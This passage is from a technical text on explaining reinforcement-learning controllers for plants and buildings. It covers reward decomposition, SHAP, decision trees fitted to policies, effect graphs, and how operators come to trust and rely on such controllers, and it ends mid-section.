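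The break-even point lies at 5/3 of the original weight. A maintenance manager who would give wear a third more weight would therefore disagree with the chart but still agree with the decision. The calculation assumes that the rest of the policy stays the same. A controller retrained with the new weight would also start its machines less often at other times, and all four numbers could change.

The wear bar also depends on what the controller would do after waiting. If every start carries a penalty of 3 units, as in the hypothetical plant of the previous section, a difference of −3.0 means that waiting is expected to avoid a start altogether. If the controller would start the generator an hour later anyway, the bar would be close to zero, because the generator starts in both cases. An operator would therefore be wrong to read the bar as the penalty for pressing the start button.

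### From one decision to a longer period

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition* (Lemos, 2022), a master's thesis at TU Delft, applied the method to a simulated Cessna Citation 500. The controller operated the elevator, the control surface that pitches the nose up or down. Twenty times a second, it moved the elevator 0.1 degrees in either direction or left it alone. The reward had three parts: following a target pitch angle, keeping the load on passengers between 0.7 and 1.3 g, and staying above 1,900 metres.

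Two and a half seconds into one test, the aircraft was pitching down more slowly than the target required, and the controller left the elevator where it was. The decisive reason not to pitch down faster was passenger comfort, because the load was already at its lower limit, while the decisive reason not to ease off was the pitch target. The explanation depends on which alternative the decision is compared with, so a question about why the controller made it needs to specify the alternative.

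Lemos found charts of the raw component Q-values almost useless for this decision, because the bars for all three actions looked nearly the same. The differences between actions were much easier to read. A small comparison suggested that splitting the reward had little effect on the controller's performance, but training took considerably longer.

An operator can't study 20 decisions a second, so Lemos added the *dominant reward explanation*. For every moment in a chosen period, it compares the action taken with each alternative, works out the sufficient positive reasons and counts how often each reward type appears among them. One second of flight yields 40 comparisons. The count shows which goals usually drove the behaviour, but it doesn't measure how much was at stake. A safety term that decides three comparisons in an hour would have a far lower count than a comfort term that decides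 thousands of trivial ones, even if the safety term prevented a serious loss of altitude each time.

*Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) presents XRL-DINE, a method designed for software that keeps learning while it runs. XRL-DINE instead picks out the moments worth examining. It marks a decision when the choice of action makes a large difference to at least one reward component and the controller didn't take the best action for that component. The user sets the threshold for "large", and in simulated runs covering 62,000 steps, changing it moved the share of marked decisions from almost none to all. XRL-DINE also marks points where a component's expected value is higher, or lower, than in every state the controller could reach next.

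The test system was a simulated website. The controller could add or remove servers, or adjust a "dimmer" that sets how many visitors receive optional content such as recommendations. This content earns revenue but uses computing power. The reward weighted user satisfaction at 4, revenue at 2 and server costs at 1. When traffic rose, the controller stopped serving optional content and ran eight servers instead of ten, giving up revenue for faster responses and lower costs. The dashboard repeatedly marked adding a server as the better action for revenue.

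At one such step, the controller chose to change nothing, narrowly preferring this to adding a server. User satisfaction had the tallest bar for doing nothing, but Feit and colleagues point out that it wasn't enough to decide the choice. The much smaller contribution from server costs decided it, so a user who looked only for the tallest bar would have changed the wrong weight.

Feit and colleagues suggest that developers who dislike the controller's strategy could adjust the reward to favour the alternative marked for revenue. But that alternative is only a single step, and its value is based on the controller adding one server immediately, then returning to its usual policy, which might remove the server a few minutes later. A controller trained mainly for revenue could therefore behave quite differently from the dashboard's suggestions.

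The return is a sum over time steps, so engineers can split it by time as well as by type. In the generator example, the +4.0 for cost might consist of −2.0 in the next hour, when the plant buys gas, and +6.0 during the evening price peak. An operator could check the second figure against the price forecast, and distrust the decision if the forecast had changed. XRL-DINE is known to handle delayed effects poorly. A new server needs time to boot, whereas the dimmer works at once, and the bars don't show this difference. A later paper on the technique proposes adding RUDDER, an existing method for decomposing delayed rewards.

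### Controllers trained without Q-values

XRL-DINE works only with controllers that choose actions by comparing Q-values, which many RL controllers don't do. In policy-based learning, training adjusts a network that outputs actions directly, often as continuous quantities such as a valve position, so there are no Q-values to split. Lemos avoided the problem by allowing only three elevator movements, but few plants could be run with such restricted controls.

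*CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) leaves the finished controller unchanged and trains a second network to predict future rewards, separately for each part of the reward. The controller is run many times in a simulator that replays recorded conditions, such as logs of internet speed. For each state and action, the discounted sum of each part of the reward over the rest of the run is recorded, and the second network learns to predict these sums. Some runs begin with an action the controller would not normally take, so that the network can also predict the consequences of alternatives.

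The predicted components estimate the same *Q_c* as before and can be plotted in the same bar charts. This works for any fixed policy, including one with continuous actions.

Patel and colleagues tested CrystalBox on two network controllers. One picks the quality of each few-second piece of a streamed video and earns reward for quality, with deductions for changes in quality and for stalling. The other sets the rate at which a computer sends data, a continuous action, and its reward combines throughput, delay and losses. On recordings not used in training, CrystalBox predicted all three components in both systems more accurately than two methods that estimate future rewards by simulating sampled recordings. It took less than 10 milliseconds per answer, compared with 50 to 250 for the sampling methods.

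In one example, a video controller chose medium quality in one situation and high quality in another, though the two had nearly identical histories. LIME, a standard tool for ranking the inputs that influenced a decision, gave much the same list for both. CrystalBox predicted that high quality would lead to stalling in the first situation but not in the second, which gives an operator a reason for the different choices.

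They also used the predictions to tune a reward. The controller was reducing video quality even in good conditions, and when stalling had a weight of 100, the stalling component was usually the main reason. At weights of 25 and 10, the controller made fewer of these reductions, and stalling was less often the main reason. In a plant, the same check could show whether a heavy penalty for cold supply makes a controller fire the boiler when the heat store is already full.

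An explanation from CrystalBox is less directly linked to the decision than one from a split Q-value. In a controller of the kind that Juozapaitis and colleagues train, the sum of the components determines the action, so the bars show values the controller used to choose it. CrystalBox's predictions don't affect the controller's choice. The predicted total can even be higher for an action the controller rejected, either because the policy is poor or because the prediction is wrong, and a reader can't tell which from the chart alone.

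When Patel and colleagues trained the controller and the predictor together, either the controller or the explanations got worse. CrystalBox also needs a simulator and a reward that is informative at nearly every step. Heating plants usually provide such a reward, since energy costs money every hour.

### When the bars mislead

The choice of components can change an explanation without changing the controller. Suppose the engineers in the generator example count wear as a maintenance expense and combine it with energy costs, which is reasonable accounting. The four differences then become three: +1.0 for expenses, +1.5 for supply and −0.5 for emissions. The generator still starts, with the same total of +2.0, but the sufficient reason is now security of supply. A maintenance manager would want to know about the wear, but the explanation no longer shows it separately because it is included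 in the positive bar for expenses.

Feit and colleagues acknowledge that a component is hard to interpret when it depends directly on another or can't be clearly separated from it. Lemos asks for components that are independent and complementary, but real plants rarely meet this condition. Burning less gas, for example, reduces both costs and emissions. Correlated components still add up to the total, but the correlation means a supplier could choose groupings that produce flattering explanations. The practical remedy is to choose the components before training and keep them fixed, match them to the performance indicators the plant already uses, and give the operator the full list of differences alongside the shortened one.

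Terms added only to help training can also distort the explanation. In the website example, the engineers subtracted 0.1 from every component whenever the controller changed anything, to discourage jerky behaviour. Doing nothing therefore improved all three components, including revenue, although it brought in no extra money. The close decision described above was between doing nothing and adding a server, so this penalty may account for part of the server-cost bar that decided it. Lemos multiplied all three rewards by ten above 1,915 metres because training was unstable otherwise. A jolt at 1,950 metres therefore gets ten times the comfort penalty of the same jolt at 1,910 metres, although it feels the same to a passenger.

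Juozapaitis and colleagues give shaping terms their own bars. In their second test, a simulated moon landing, they separated the crash penalty, landing bonus and fuel costs from the shaping reward, and split that reward into tilt, leg contact, distance from the pad and speed. A developer can then see how far the controller's choices depend on the shaping reward's hints rather than on landing safely.

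The potential-based shaping described in the previous section allows a sharper test. Its terms add up over time to −Φ(*s*), which depends on the current state and not on the action, so the shaping component's correct value is the same for every action and its difference bar should be zero. If an operator's chart shows a tall bar for it, either the component estimates are wrong or the shaping isn't potential-based.

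Errors in the estimates are usually harder to spot. If training had swapped two of the generator's differences, giving +1.5 for cost and +4.0 for supply, the total would still be +2.0 and the generator would still start, but the explanation would attribute the decision to supply instead of cost. Since the controller acts only on the total, good performance is no evidence that the components are right.

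In a real case from the flight-control thesis, the altitude component favoured pitching the nose further down at 4.2 seconds into the test, towards the limit it was meant to keep the aircraft above. The bar was small and didn't determine the action, but Lemos found that such results were common when the aircraft was far above the limit. He suspects that the controller had learned to avoid losing height only when it was already close to the limit, and recommends further research.

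Engineers can check the estimate for each part of the reward against the plant's log of that part. The discounted sum of the logged rewards after a decision should match the estimate on average. A day's log after each decision is enough if rewards a day away hardly count, as in the earlier Darmstadt calculation with a discount factor of 0.99. Patel and colleagues' accuracy test applies the same principle to held-out recordings. In a plant, the check works only for actions the controller took, but a difference bar also needs the value of the action the controller rejected, and engineers depend on the simulator for that.

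At Darmstadt, the simulator greatly underestimated how far the supply temperature would fall short under the RL controller. If the engineers had split that controller's reward into components, the supply component would probably have carried the same error. Its bar would have accurately shown the numbers behind the decision but predicted the water temperature poorly. The split would still have been useful, because an operator who saw hardly any expected shortfall on a day when the water was too cold would know which estimate to question.

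Finding the faulty component doesn't show how to repair it. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) argue that reward-based explanations need further steps before people can act on them. They suggest tracing each component's estimate back to the training experiences that most influenced it, ideally to identify which ones to remove.

### What people understood

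In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested how well 124 people who were not experts in RL understood an RL controller that they watched play a simple strategy game. One group saw no explanations, one saw bars showing the predicted reward of each type, one saw saliency maps, and one saw both. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the screen that most influenced the controller. Only the group that saw both scored significantly better than the group without explanations.

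This study therefore doesn't clearly support using reward decomposition on its own. With about 31 people in each group, it could have missed a moderate benefit, so it doesn't show that the bars were useless either. Lemos cites the experiment as evidence that the method increases trust, but it mainly compared understanding, and people can understand a controller better yet trust it less. He ran no tests with pilots himself.

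The other study, *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* by Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, tested the XRL-DINE dashboard on the website example. It collected 54 complete responses to an online questionnaire in January and February 2023. The participants took the role of software engineers, but 82% were students or researchers and only 11% worked in industry. They answered eight single-choice questions about why the system was in a certain state, why the controller had made a particular decision, and which goals it was pursuing.

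On average, participants got 76% of the questions right, compared with 21% for random answers, and a third of them answered all eight correctly. The lowest scores, 61% and 63%, were on two questions about why the controller had made a particular decision and how certain it had been. Participants also took much longer on these two questions than on most of the others.

Part of that difficulty may come from the dashboard's wording. Feit and colleagues had called the marked decisions "important interactions", but the user study labelled them "uncertain actions". The calculation is still based on whether the choice of action makes a large difference to a component of the reward. A large difference indicates a conflict between goals, but it is weak evidence of whether the controller has enough experience to estimate the outcome. An operator who sees "uncertain" might take over from a controller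 that had estimated both options well but had to trade one goal against another.

The study had no comparison group. Metzger and colleagues argue that one would have been unfair, because people without the dashboard could only have guessed. But the dashboard also displays the system's measurements, the actions taken and the rewards received. A group with only those records could have answered some of the questions, and comparing the two groups' scores would have shown what the decomposition added. The researchers withheld the reward function from everyone to test whether participants could infer the goals from the dashboard alone. A plant operator could have the formula and its weights on paper, so a fairer test of the dashboard's value would compare it with a printed copy of them.

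Participants rated the dashboard's usefulness positively in 64% of their answers and negatively in 15%. They rated its ease of use positively in 53% and negatively in 28%, and almost a third had trouble learning to operate it. Only 22 of the 54 participants had correctly answered all the control questions about the introductory material, and those 22 got 82% of the tasks right. For a control room, the number who had misread something before they began is more worrying than the gap between those 22 and the rest. An operator in training could ask for help with the introduction, but the participants were filling in an online questionnaire and could not.

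## Explaining a policy by its inputs, by simpler rules and by its effects

The bar charts in the previous section require a reward with named parts. An engineer who has only the finished controller can still feed it chosen readings, record what it does and build a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of a policy produced after training. Attributing an action to inputs shows an operator which readings led the controller to choose it. Simpler rules fitted to the policy predict what the controller will do in a given situation. A record of effects shows what has usually happened in the plant after each action. All three methods work without the reward function, so they do not show what a decision was meant to achieve.

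### Which readings moved the output

The most direct way to probe a policy is a *perturbation test*, which changes one reading, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the output moves in a sensible direction. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on an RL controller for a tool factory's compressed-air system. The system has three 30-kilowatt compressors, two variable-speed and one fixed-speed. The controller receives the tank pressure, the load of each compressor, and a forecast of air demand that extends 5 to 25 seconds ahead, depending on the version.

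The researchers varied the demand forecast from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor, at five fixed pressures. With one compressor, output rose smoothly with forecast demand, while with three it rose in jumps, much as conventional schedules start one machine after another. An experienced operator can judge such curves without knowing about neural networks. But the pressures ranged from 7.9 to 8.3 bar, and the system's upper limit is 8 bar. Four of the five curves therefore describe a plant at or above its limit, and none covers the low pressures at which tools would run short of air.

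Sweeping by hand soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. *Gradient sensitivity* instead takes the slope of the policy's output with respect to each input *j*, and averages its size over many states:

$$G_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \pi(s_i)}{\partial s_j}\right|$$

A slope describes only the effect of very small changes. If a policy starts a machine whenever the pressure falls below 7 bar, the slope is zero at both 6.9 and 7.1 bar, so the pressure appears not to matter.

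SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) measures larger changes. It borrows a formula from game theory for sharing a payout fairly among players. The inputs are the players, and the payout is the difference between the controller's output in this state and its average output. For input *j* in the full set of inputs *F*, the share is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

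Here *v(S)* is the average output when the inputs in *S* have their actual values and the software fills in the rest from a collection of background states. With two inputs, each bracket has a weight of one half. Take an invented compressor controller in a state with low pressure and high forecast demand:

| Inputs set to their actual values | Average output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
| Low pressure only | 60% |
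| High forecast only | 55% |
| Both | 90% |

The shares are

$$\phi_{\text{pressure}} = \tfrac12(60-50)+\tfrac12(90-55) = 22.5$$

$$\phi_{\text{forecast}} = \tfrac12(55-50)+\tfrac12(90-60) = 17.5$$

and they add up to the 40 points between average and actual output. Changing one input at a time would have shown effects of 10 and 5 and missed the other 25 points, which arise only when both conditions hold. The Shapley formula divides those 25 equally.

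Bezold and colleagues drew such breakdowns for nine combinations of pressure and forecast. At minimum pressure with no demand expected, the pressure reading contributed +5.55 and the forecast −5.24 in the study's normalised units, and the total was slightly below average. The output alone would not have shown that two strong influences had nearly cancelled out.

Averaged over many states, both SHAP and the gradients ranked pressure first in all four versions of the controller. They agreed less on the other inputs. With three compressors and a one-step forecast, the forecast scored 0.99 by SHAP and 0.54 by gradient, where pressure scored 1. In another version, the load of one compressor scored 0.28 by SHAP and 0.08 by gradient. These attributions are for the compressors' combined output, so an operator can't use them to find out why one machine started and not another.

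Bezold and colleagues applied SHAP to a controller after only five rounds of training, and the load of one compressor ranked above the pressure. They conclude that attributions are informative only for a reasonably competent policy. One could equally say that SHAP worked, because an odd ranking is a sign of an incompetent controller. A sensible ranking is weaker evidence of competence, because the averages ignore the sign of each contribution. A controller that cut its output whenever the pressure fell could produce the same ranking as a good one. The researchers' scatter plots do keep the sign, and they show that low pressure raised the output, as it should.

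In this study's simulation, which was fed with recorded demand, the RL controller used about 4% less energy on one representative day than the factory's installed controller, whose exact logic is proprietary. The RL controller saved this energy by running at a lower average pressure.

*Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization* (Stobert, Lademann and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger application, a simulation of the central cooling system of a metal-processing plant. Every two minutes the controller reads 36 inputs and sets 13 outputs, which switch cooling towers, pumps and chillers and position two valves. Its energy costs were 29% below those of conventional rules in the year used for training and 15.7% below in a year not used for training. An exact Shapley calculation with 36 inputs would involve about 69 billion combinations, so the software estimates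 each input's share from a sample.

The researchers explained the controller's decisions on one hot September day from the training year, on which the saving reached 40%. The controller used free cooling, in which the towers remove heat without the chillers, whenever conditions allowed. It started the chillers only when temperatures inside the system showed that the towers couldn't reject enough heat. Electricity prices and weather had little influence on its decisions.

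The controller in that study never ran the plant. *AI control improves energy efficiency in industrial cooling* (2026) reports on a real cooling system at the pharmaceutical company Merck, part of a research project that Lademann coordinated. The system used 21% less electricity in its first three months under AI-optimised control than under conventional control. But it used a different controller, and the result doesn't test the explanation.

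A single day is also weak evidence that prices hardly matter over a year. The finding about the weather has the further problem that the internal temperature sensors already provide much of the information about the weather, because cooling towers return warmer water on hot, humid days.

Suppose a tank sensor and an outdoor sensor always move together, and both now read 10 points above average. Policy A raises its output by the tank reading alone, and policy B by the average of the two, so they act identically in every state that can occur. The usual SHAP software fills in a missing input without regard to the others. It assigns 10 to the tank and 0 to the outdoor sensor under A, but 5 to each under B. Another version of SHAP, which fills in only values that fit the known readings, assigns 5 to each sensor under both policies, even though A doesn't use the outdoor sensor. An operator who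 concludes from the usual version that "the weather has little influence" could wrongly expect the controller to behave the same in a heatwave. Adding up the shares of related inputs avoids the ambiguity, since the total here is 10 either way.

A correct attribution can show which sensor reading influenced an action without showing what the action was for. At high pressure the compressed-air controller cut its output, and SHAP attributed the cut to the pressure reading. Bezold and colleagues infer that the policy had learned that compressing air takes more energy at high pressure. But the reward also penalises pressure above a reference value, and that penalty alone could produce the same behaviour. Splitting the reward into parts could distinguish these two explanations. The controller's behaviour at low pressure is even harder to explain, because it raised its output although the published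 reward formula contains no penalty for low pressure. Stobert and colleagues' cooling controller started one of two identical chillers more often than the other, and an engineer would want to know whether that serves a purpose or is an accident of training.

Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, reject SHAP for RL controllers altogether. They consider its attributions unstable because a policy's behaviour unfolds over a sequence of states and actions. This is a good objection to claims about long-run behaviour, but for a single decision a policy is usually an ordinary function of its inputs, so the Shapley shares are well defined. The compressed-air controller is a partial exception because its network also uses a memory of earlier steps, which an attribution to present readings leaves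 out.

Butt and colleagues instead removed one input at a time and retrained the controller. They used data recorded in the summer of 2024 from an office building with solar panels and a battery at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). Their best controller earned €568 more than the existing control on data held back from training. Retrained without the battery's charge level, it lost €294. It earned €31 without the electricity price and €33 without humidity. Removing the current demand raised the profit to €591. Humidity seems unlikely to matter as much to a battery as the price of electricity, and because the study gives only one result per case, chance differences between training runs may explain that result. The test is more useful to a buyer who wants to know whether a controller could manage without a sensor than to an operator, because the retrained policy isn't the one running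 the building.

### Fitting simpler rules to the policy

Before a night shift, an operator wants to know what the controller will do if the battery is full and the price drops. Simple rules can predict this, whereas attributions don't. To get these rules, engineers run the trained policy, record each state and the resulting action, and fit a *decision tree* to these pairs. Each path through the tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

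Suppose the record contains ten decisions, six to charge a battery and four to discharge it. The Gini index, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, here 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. The question "is the battery more than 90% full?" puts three of the discharges in one group and the other seven decisions in another. The first group has an index of 0 and the second about 0.24, so the average weighted by group size is 0.17. The algorithm compares the available questions, keeps the one with the lowest average, and repeats the search within each group. For continuous actions, such as a valve position, it minimises the squared error, and each end point of the tree gives the average action in its group.

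With that one question, the tree chooses the same action as the policy in nine of the ten cases. This share is its *fidelity*:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[T(s_i)=\pi(s_i)\big]$$

where *T* is the tree and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the one mismatch was a discharge during an evening price peak, the tree is 90% faithful and wrong in the most profitable hour of the day.

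A tree that takes over the plant needs a different test. One wrong action can lead to a state the policy would have avoided, where the tree has few examples to go by and can make further errors. Engineers therefore let the tree run the simulated plant and compare the resulting costs and comfort with the policy's. The two tests can give different results. Razzano, Brandi and colleagues (2025), in *Rule extraction from deep reinforcement learning controller and comparative analysis*, cite work on smart glazing in which rules extracted from an MPC controller reproduced only 60–65% of its control signal over a simulated year. The rules still performed within about 1% of the controller, so many of the mismatches evidently had little effect on performance.

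Razzano and colleagues studied an air-handling unit, the central machine that cools and distributes air, in a simulated five-zone office in Turin. Every half hour, their RL controller set the temperature of the chilled water, the position of the chiller valve and the damper that mixes in outdoor air. The researchers fitted one decision tree to each action and obtained 22 rules. One rule sets the chilled water to 11 °C if the supply air is below 13 °C and the air damper for the core of the building is more than 68% open. A technician can check such a rule, and ordinary building-automation systems can run it.

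Over a simulated July, the rules used 967 kWh of electricity, 3% more than the RL policy's 938 kWh. The two standard control sequences in the test, published by the American engineering society ASHRAE, used 1,146 and 1,179 kWh. The rules fell further behind the RL policy on comfort. Deviations from the 23–25 °C band added up to 4.1 °C under the rules and 0.6 °C under the RL policy, compared with 14.8 and 9.9 °C under the standard sequences. The test was lenient because the researchers had fitted the trees to the same month and supplied perfect weather forecasts.

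The valve tree shows how an average can hide large errors. Its mean absolute error was 0.056 on a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (open), which Razzano and colleagues call fairly accurate, and its mean squared error was 0.022. A tree that matched the policy exactly six times out of seven and missed by about 40% of the valve's range the seventh time would produce about the same two figures. The real errors may follow a different pattern, but they can't all be small. One rule for the water temperature came from states the RL policy had visited but never applied once the rules ran the building, because they led the plant through somewhat different states.

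The worst losses come from a factory's heating and cooling supply, with a heat and power unit, a boiler, a heat pump and storage tanks. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization*, Stobert, Ranzau and colleagues first fitted trees to the plant's conventional rules as a check. The trees recovered the rules and cost about the same to run, around 32,000 units a year against 31,648 for the original rules. The researchers then fitted trees to an RL policy that ran the simulated plant at a cost of 25,322 units. The best tree-based controller cost 147,891 units, almost six times as much, and some of its trees were dozens of levels deep. Limiting the trees to ten levels, which are still hard to read, raised the cost to more than 220,000 units.

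Separate trees for each machine and each month did better at first, matching the RL policy's costs exactly in six of the twelve months. In a second year, which the trees had not seen, their costs totalled about 219,000 units, against 31,000 for the RL policy. The exact matches had come from memorising the training data, and Stobert and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting.

The study's tree for the plant's immersion heater illustrates the problem of rare states. The RL policy never used the heater in the training year, so the tree had no branches and always gave the answer "off". Its fidelity on that year's data was perfect, but it could never have switched the heater on, even in an emergency in which the RL policy might have done so. Engineers can reduce this risk by generating rare states in the simulator, recording what the policy does in them, and adding the results to the tree's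 training data.

At KIT, the tree's first split was on whether the battery was more than 90% full, in which case it discharged. Further splits used the price, the price forecast for the next half hour and humidity. The tree earned €29, about 5% of the RL policy's €568. Part of the loss may come from reducing a continuous charging current to "charge", "idle" and "discharge", but the study reports no fidelity score to help separate the causes. A second tree, fitted to the existing control, did €1,420 worse than that control. It also misrepresented how the battery was already being run, because it had no "idle" action, whereas Butt and colleagues describe the existing control as idling at night.

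### Linking actions to what happens afterwards

Sensor attributions and trees describe how a policy gets from readings to actions, but an operator may be more interested in what the plant does next. *EXPLORA* (2023) presents a method that explains an RL controller's actions by their effects on the network. It is for controllers in Open RAN, an open design for mobile phone networks, and the researchers tested it on Colosseum, a large emulator of wireless networks.

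The controller in these tests divides 50 blocks of radio capacity among three groups of users with different needs for speed and delay, and chooses a scheduling method for each group. In presenting their method, Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues explain why SHAP and decision trees worked poorly for them. A separate network first compresses the users' measurements, so SHAP could rank only the compressed values, which mean nothing to an engineer. The controller's decisions also depend on its earlier ones, and each action changes several settings at once.

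EXPLORA instead builds a graph. Each node represents an action the controller has taken, such as "36, 3 and 11 blocks, with scheduling methods 1, 2 and 2", and stores the KPI values measured after it, for example the transmission rate and the amount of data waiting. Arrows show which action followed which. The software sorts these transitions into four classes: the controller repeated the action, kept only the division of blocks, kept only the scheduling, or changed both. A small decision tree then summarises what tended to happen to the KPIs in each class. For one controller trained for high throughput, transitions that kept the scheduling method lowered the throughput of the group that needs high data rates.

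A heating plant could keep the same record. The node "boiler on, store discharging" would list the supply temperatures and costs measured over the next half hour, and an operator could see that the controller usually moves from there to "boiler on, store charging". The labels are KPIs that people at the plant already know, which is an advantage over a ranking of 36 sensors.

The record shows what followed an action, but the action may not be the cause. A controller fires the boiler on the coldest mornings, so the node for "boiler on" could show the lowest supply temperatures. An operator who took this as an effect of firing the boiler would wrongly conclude that the boiler cools the water. Comparing actions only under similar weather and demand would help, though it divides the data into smaller groups. Fiandrino and colleagues acknowledge that cause and effect are unclear when actions depend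 on past ones.

This matters more when the record changes what the controller does. EXPLORA can search the graph before an action takes effect and replace the action with one that brought higher throughput or reward in the past. The researchers report better KPIs for users as a result. A misleading average does little harm in an emulator, but in the boiler example the same procedure could keep the boiler off on a freezing morning because warmer water had followed "boiler off" in the past.

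### Explain the black box or replace it

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of trying to explain black-box ones. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would itself be a readable model that could replace it. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users don't know which those are. She also disputed the belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful, well-structured variables. Most sensor readings from a plant are of that kind. Stobert, Ranzau and colleagues cite her article as support for a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, although her view is close to the opposite.

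Researchers give two main reasons for keeping the black box. Butt and colleagues write that their trees can't replace the RL controller because its use of forecasts to charge in advance is too complex for the trees to capture. Others don't want to replace the controller. Bezold and colleagues use perturbation tests and SHAP to check a policy for implausible behaviour before it is connected to a plant, and such tests can find faults without describing the policy completely.

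The figures for trees that ran the plant themselves are mixed:

| Measure | RL policy | Rules or trees fitted to it | Existing or standard control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air handling, electricity in July (kWh, lower is better) | 938 | 967 | 1,146 and 1,179 |
| Air handling, comfort deviations (°C, lower is better) | 0.6 | 4.1 | 14.8 and 9.9 |
| KIT battery, profit against existing control (€, higher is better) | 568 | 29 | 0 |
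| Factory energy supply, training year (cost units, lower is better) | 25,322 | 147,891 | 31,648 |

In the air-handling unit, replacing the policy with the simpler rules looks like the better choice on this evidence. The rules kept 86% of the electricity saving over the better of the two standard sequences. Once they run the building, they also describe its control exactly, so their fidelity to the original policy no longer matters. At KIT, replacement lost almost all of the gain. In the factory, the trees were harder to read and far more expensive than the rules already in use, so they are not worth installing.

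The equipment may explain the difference. A small error in a damper position changes the airflow slightly, and the next decision can correct it. But if the threshold for starting a heat and power unit is slightly wrong, the unit makes one start too many or too few, and the effects last for hours because heat is stored. This is a guess based on few cases. The range of weather may also matter, since the factory trees had to cover a full year and the air-handling rules only one July.

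However, these results don't refute Rudin, who proposed building readable models directly, whereas all three studies first trained a neural network and then imitated it. A tree that imitates a policy badly may still control the plant well if engineers adjust its splits to lower the plant's costs rather than to match the network's actions. The table's fairest estimate of the extra cost of a readable controller comes from the factory's conventional rules, which cost 25% more than the RL policy in simulation. A direct test would train a short rule set and a neural network on the same reward and compare them on a year of data that neither had seen. Until someone does that for a given plant, its owner can at least ask the supplier for the cost of the best readable controller on unseen data, and pay for the black box only if it saves enough to be worthwhile.

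## When an operator's trust is warranted

If a plant owner decides that the savings justify a controller nobody can interpret, operators still have to supervise it. They should leave it running when it performs well and intervene when it doesn't. Most research on how operators make this choice uses the term "trust", which can mean an operator's attitude, a quality of the controller or a way of acting. Studies that measure one of these often draw conclusions about another.

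### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) provides a widely used definition of *trust* as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, in the expectation that they will do something important to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. *Trustworthiness* is a quality of the trusted party, and the paper divides it into ability, benevolence and integrity. A controller has abilities but no intentions, so questions about benevolence and integrity concern its supplier. *Reliance* is behaviour, and an operator relies on a controller by leaving it in charge or carrying out its advice.

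People can trust an AI adviser without relying on it. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) describe a student, P30, who had an AI adviser during a simulated plant upset. P30 followed the written procedures instead and failed to bring the plant under control, but gave the AI a higher trust score than a student who had followed its advice did. The researchers infer that P30 thought the advice would have led to a better outcome.

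Conversely, an operator with forty alarms on her screen might accept every recommendation because she has no time to check any of them, and say afterwards that she trusted none. A manager who saw only the logs would wrongly conclude that she trusted the system and P30 did not.

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See called trust *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. They used *resolution* to mean how finely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose a heating controller is excellent on ordinary days and poor in a cold snap. An operator who trusts it moderately all year may have the right amount of trust on average, but still intervene too often on ordinary days and too late in a cold snap.

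In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two ways of relying badly on automation. *Misuse* is relying on it when one shouldn't, and *disuse* is neglecting it when it would help. Both terms describe behaviour, so an operator handling forty alarms can misuse a controller even if she distrusts it.

Even calibrated trust may have little basis. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Alon Jacovi, Ana Marasović and colleagues called trust *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it. In principle, one can test this by making the system worse and seeing whether trust falls. An operator who trusts a good controller because its dashboard looks professional fails this test, since he would trust a bad controller with the same dashboard just as much. Jacovi and colleagues also tie trust to a particular undertaking, which they call a contract.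 For example, an operator might reasonably trust a controller to keep costs down but not to keep the water at 70 °C.

They distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Trust is *intrinsic* when a person can follow how the system reaches its decisions and finds the reasoning sound, and *extrinsic* when it comes from tests or a track record. Explanations are meant to build intrinsic trust, but an operator with good test results could have warranted trust in a controller without understanding it at all.

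### Appropriate reliance as two rates

If an RL controller gives advice, its recommendations divide into right ones, which lead to a better result than the operator's own action would have, and wrong ones. Appropriate reliance then consists of two rates:

$$A = \frac{\text{right recommendations accepted}}{\text{all right recommendations}} \qquad B = \frac{\text{wrong recommendations rejected}}{\text{all wrong recommendations}}$$

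Disuse lowers *A* and misuse lowers *B*. For a controller that acts directly, accepting means leaving it alone and rejecting means overriding it.

Suppose a controller makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, to each of three invented operators:

| Operator | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones rejected (of 20) | *A* | *B* | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
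| Accepts four in five at random | 64 | 4 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Checks each one | 72 | 15 | 90% | 75% | 77% |

If a controller gives 100 recommendations and 80 are right, an operator who accepts 80 at random would look perfectly calibrated on a chart of average trust against average reliability. That operator would catch, on average, 4of the 20 mistakes. An operator who checks the recommendations accepts nearly the same share but catches 15.

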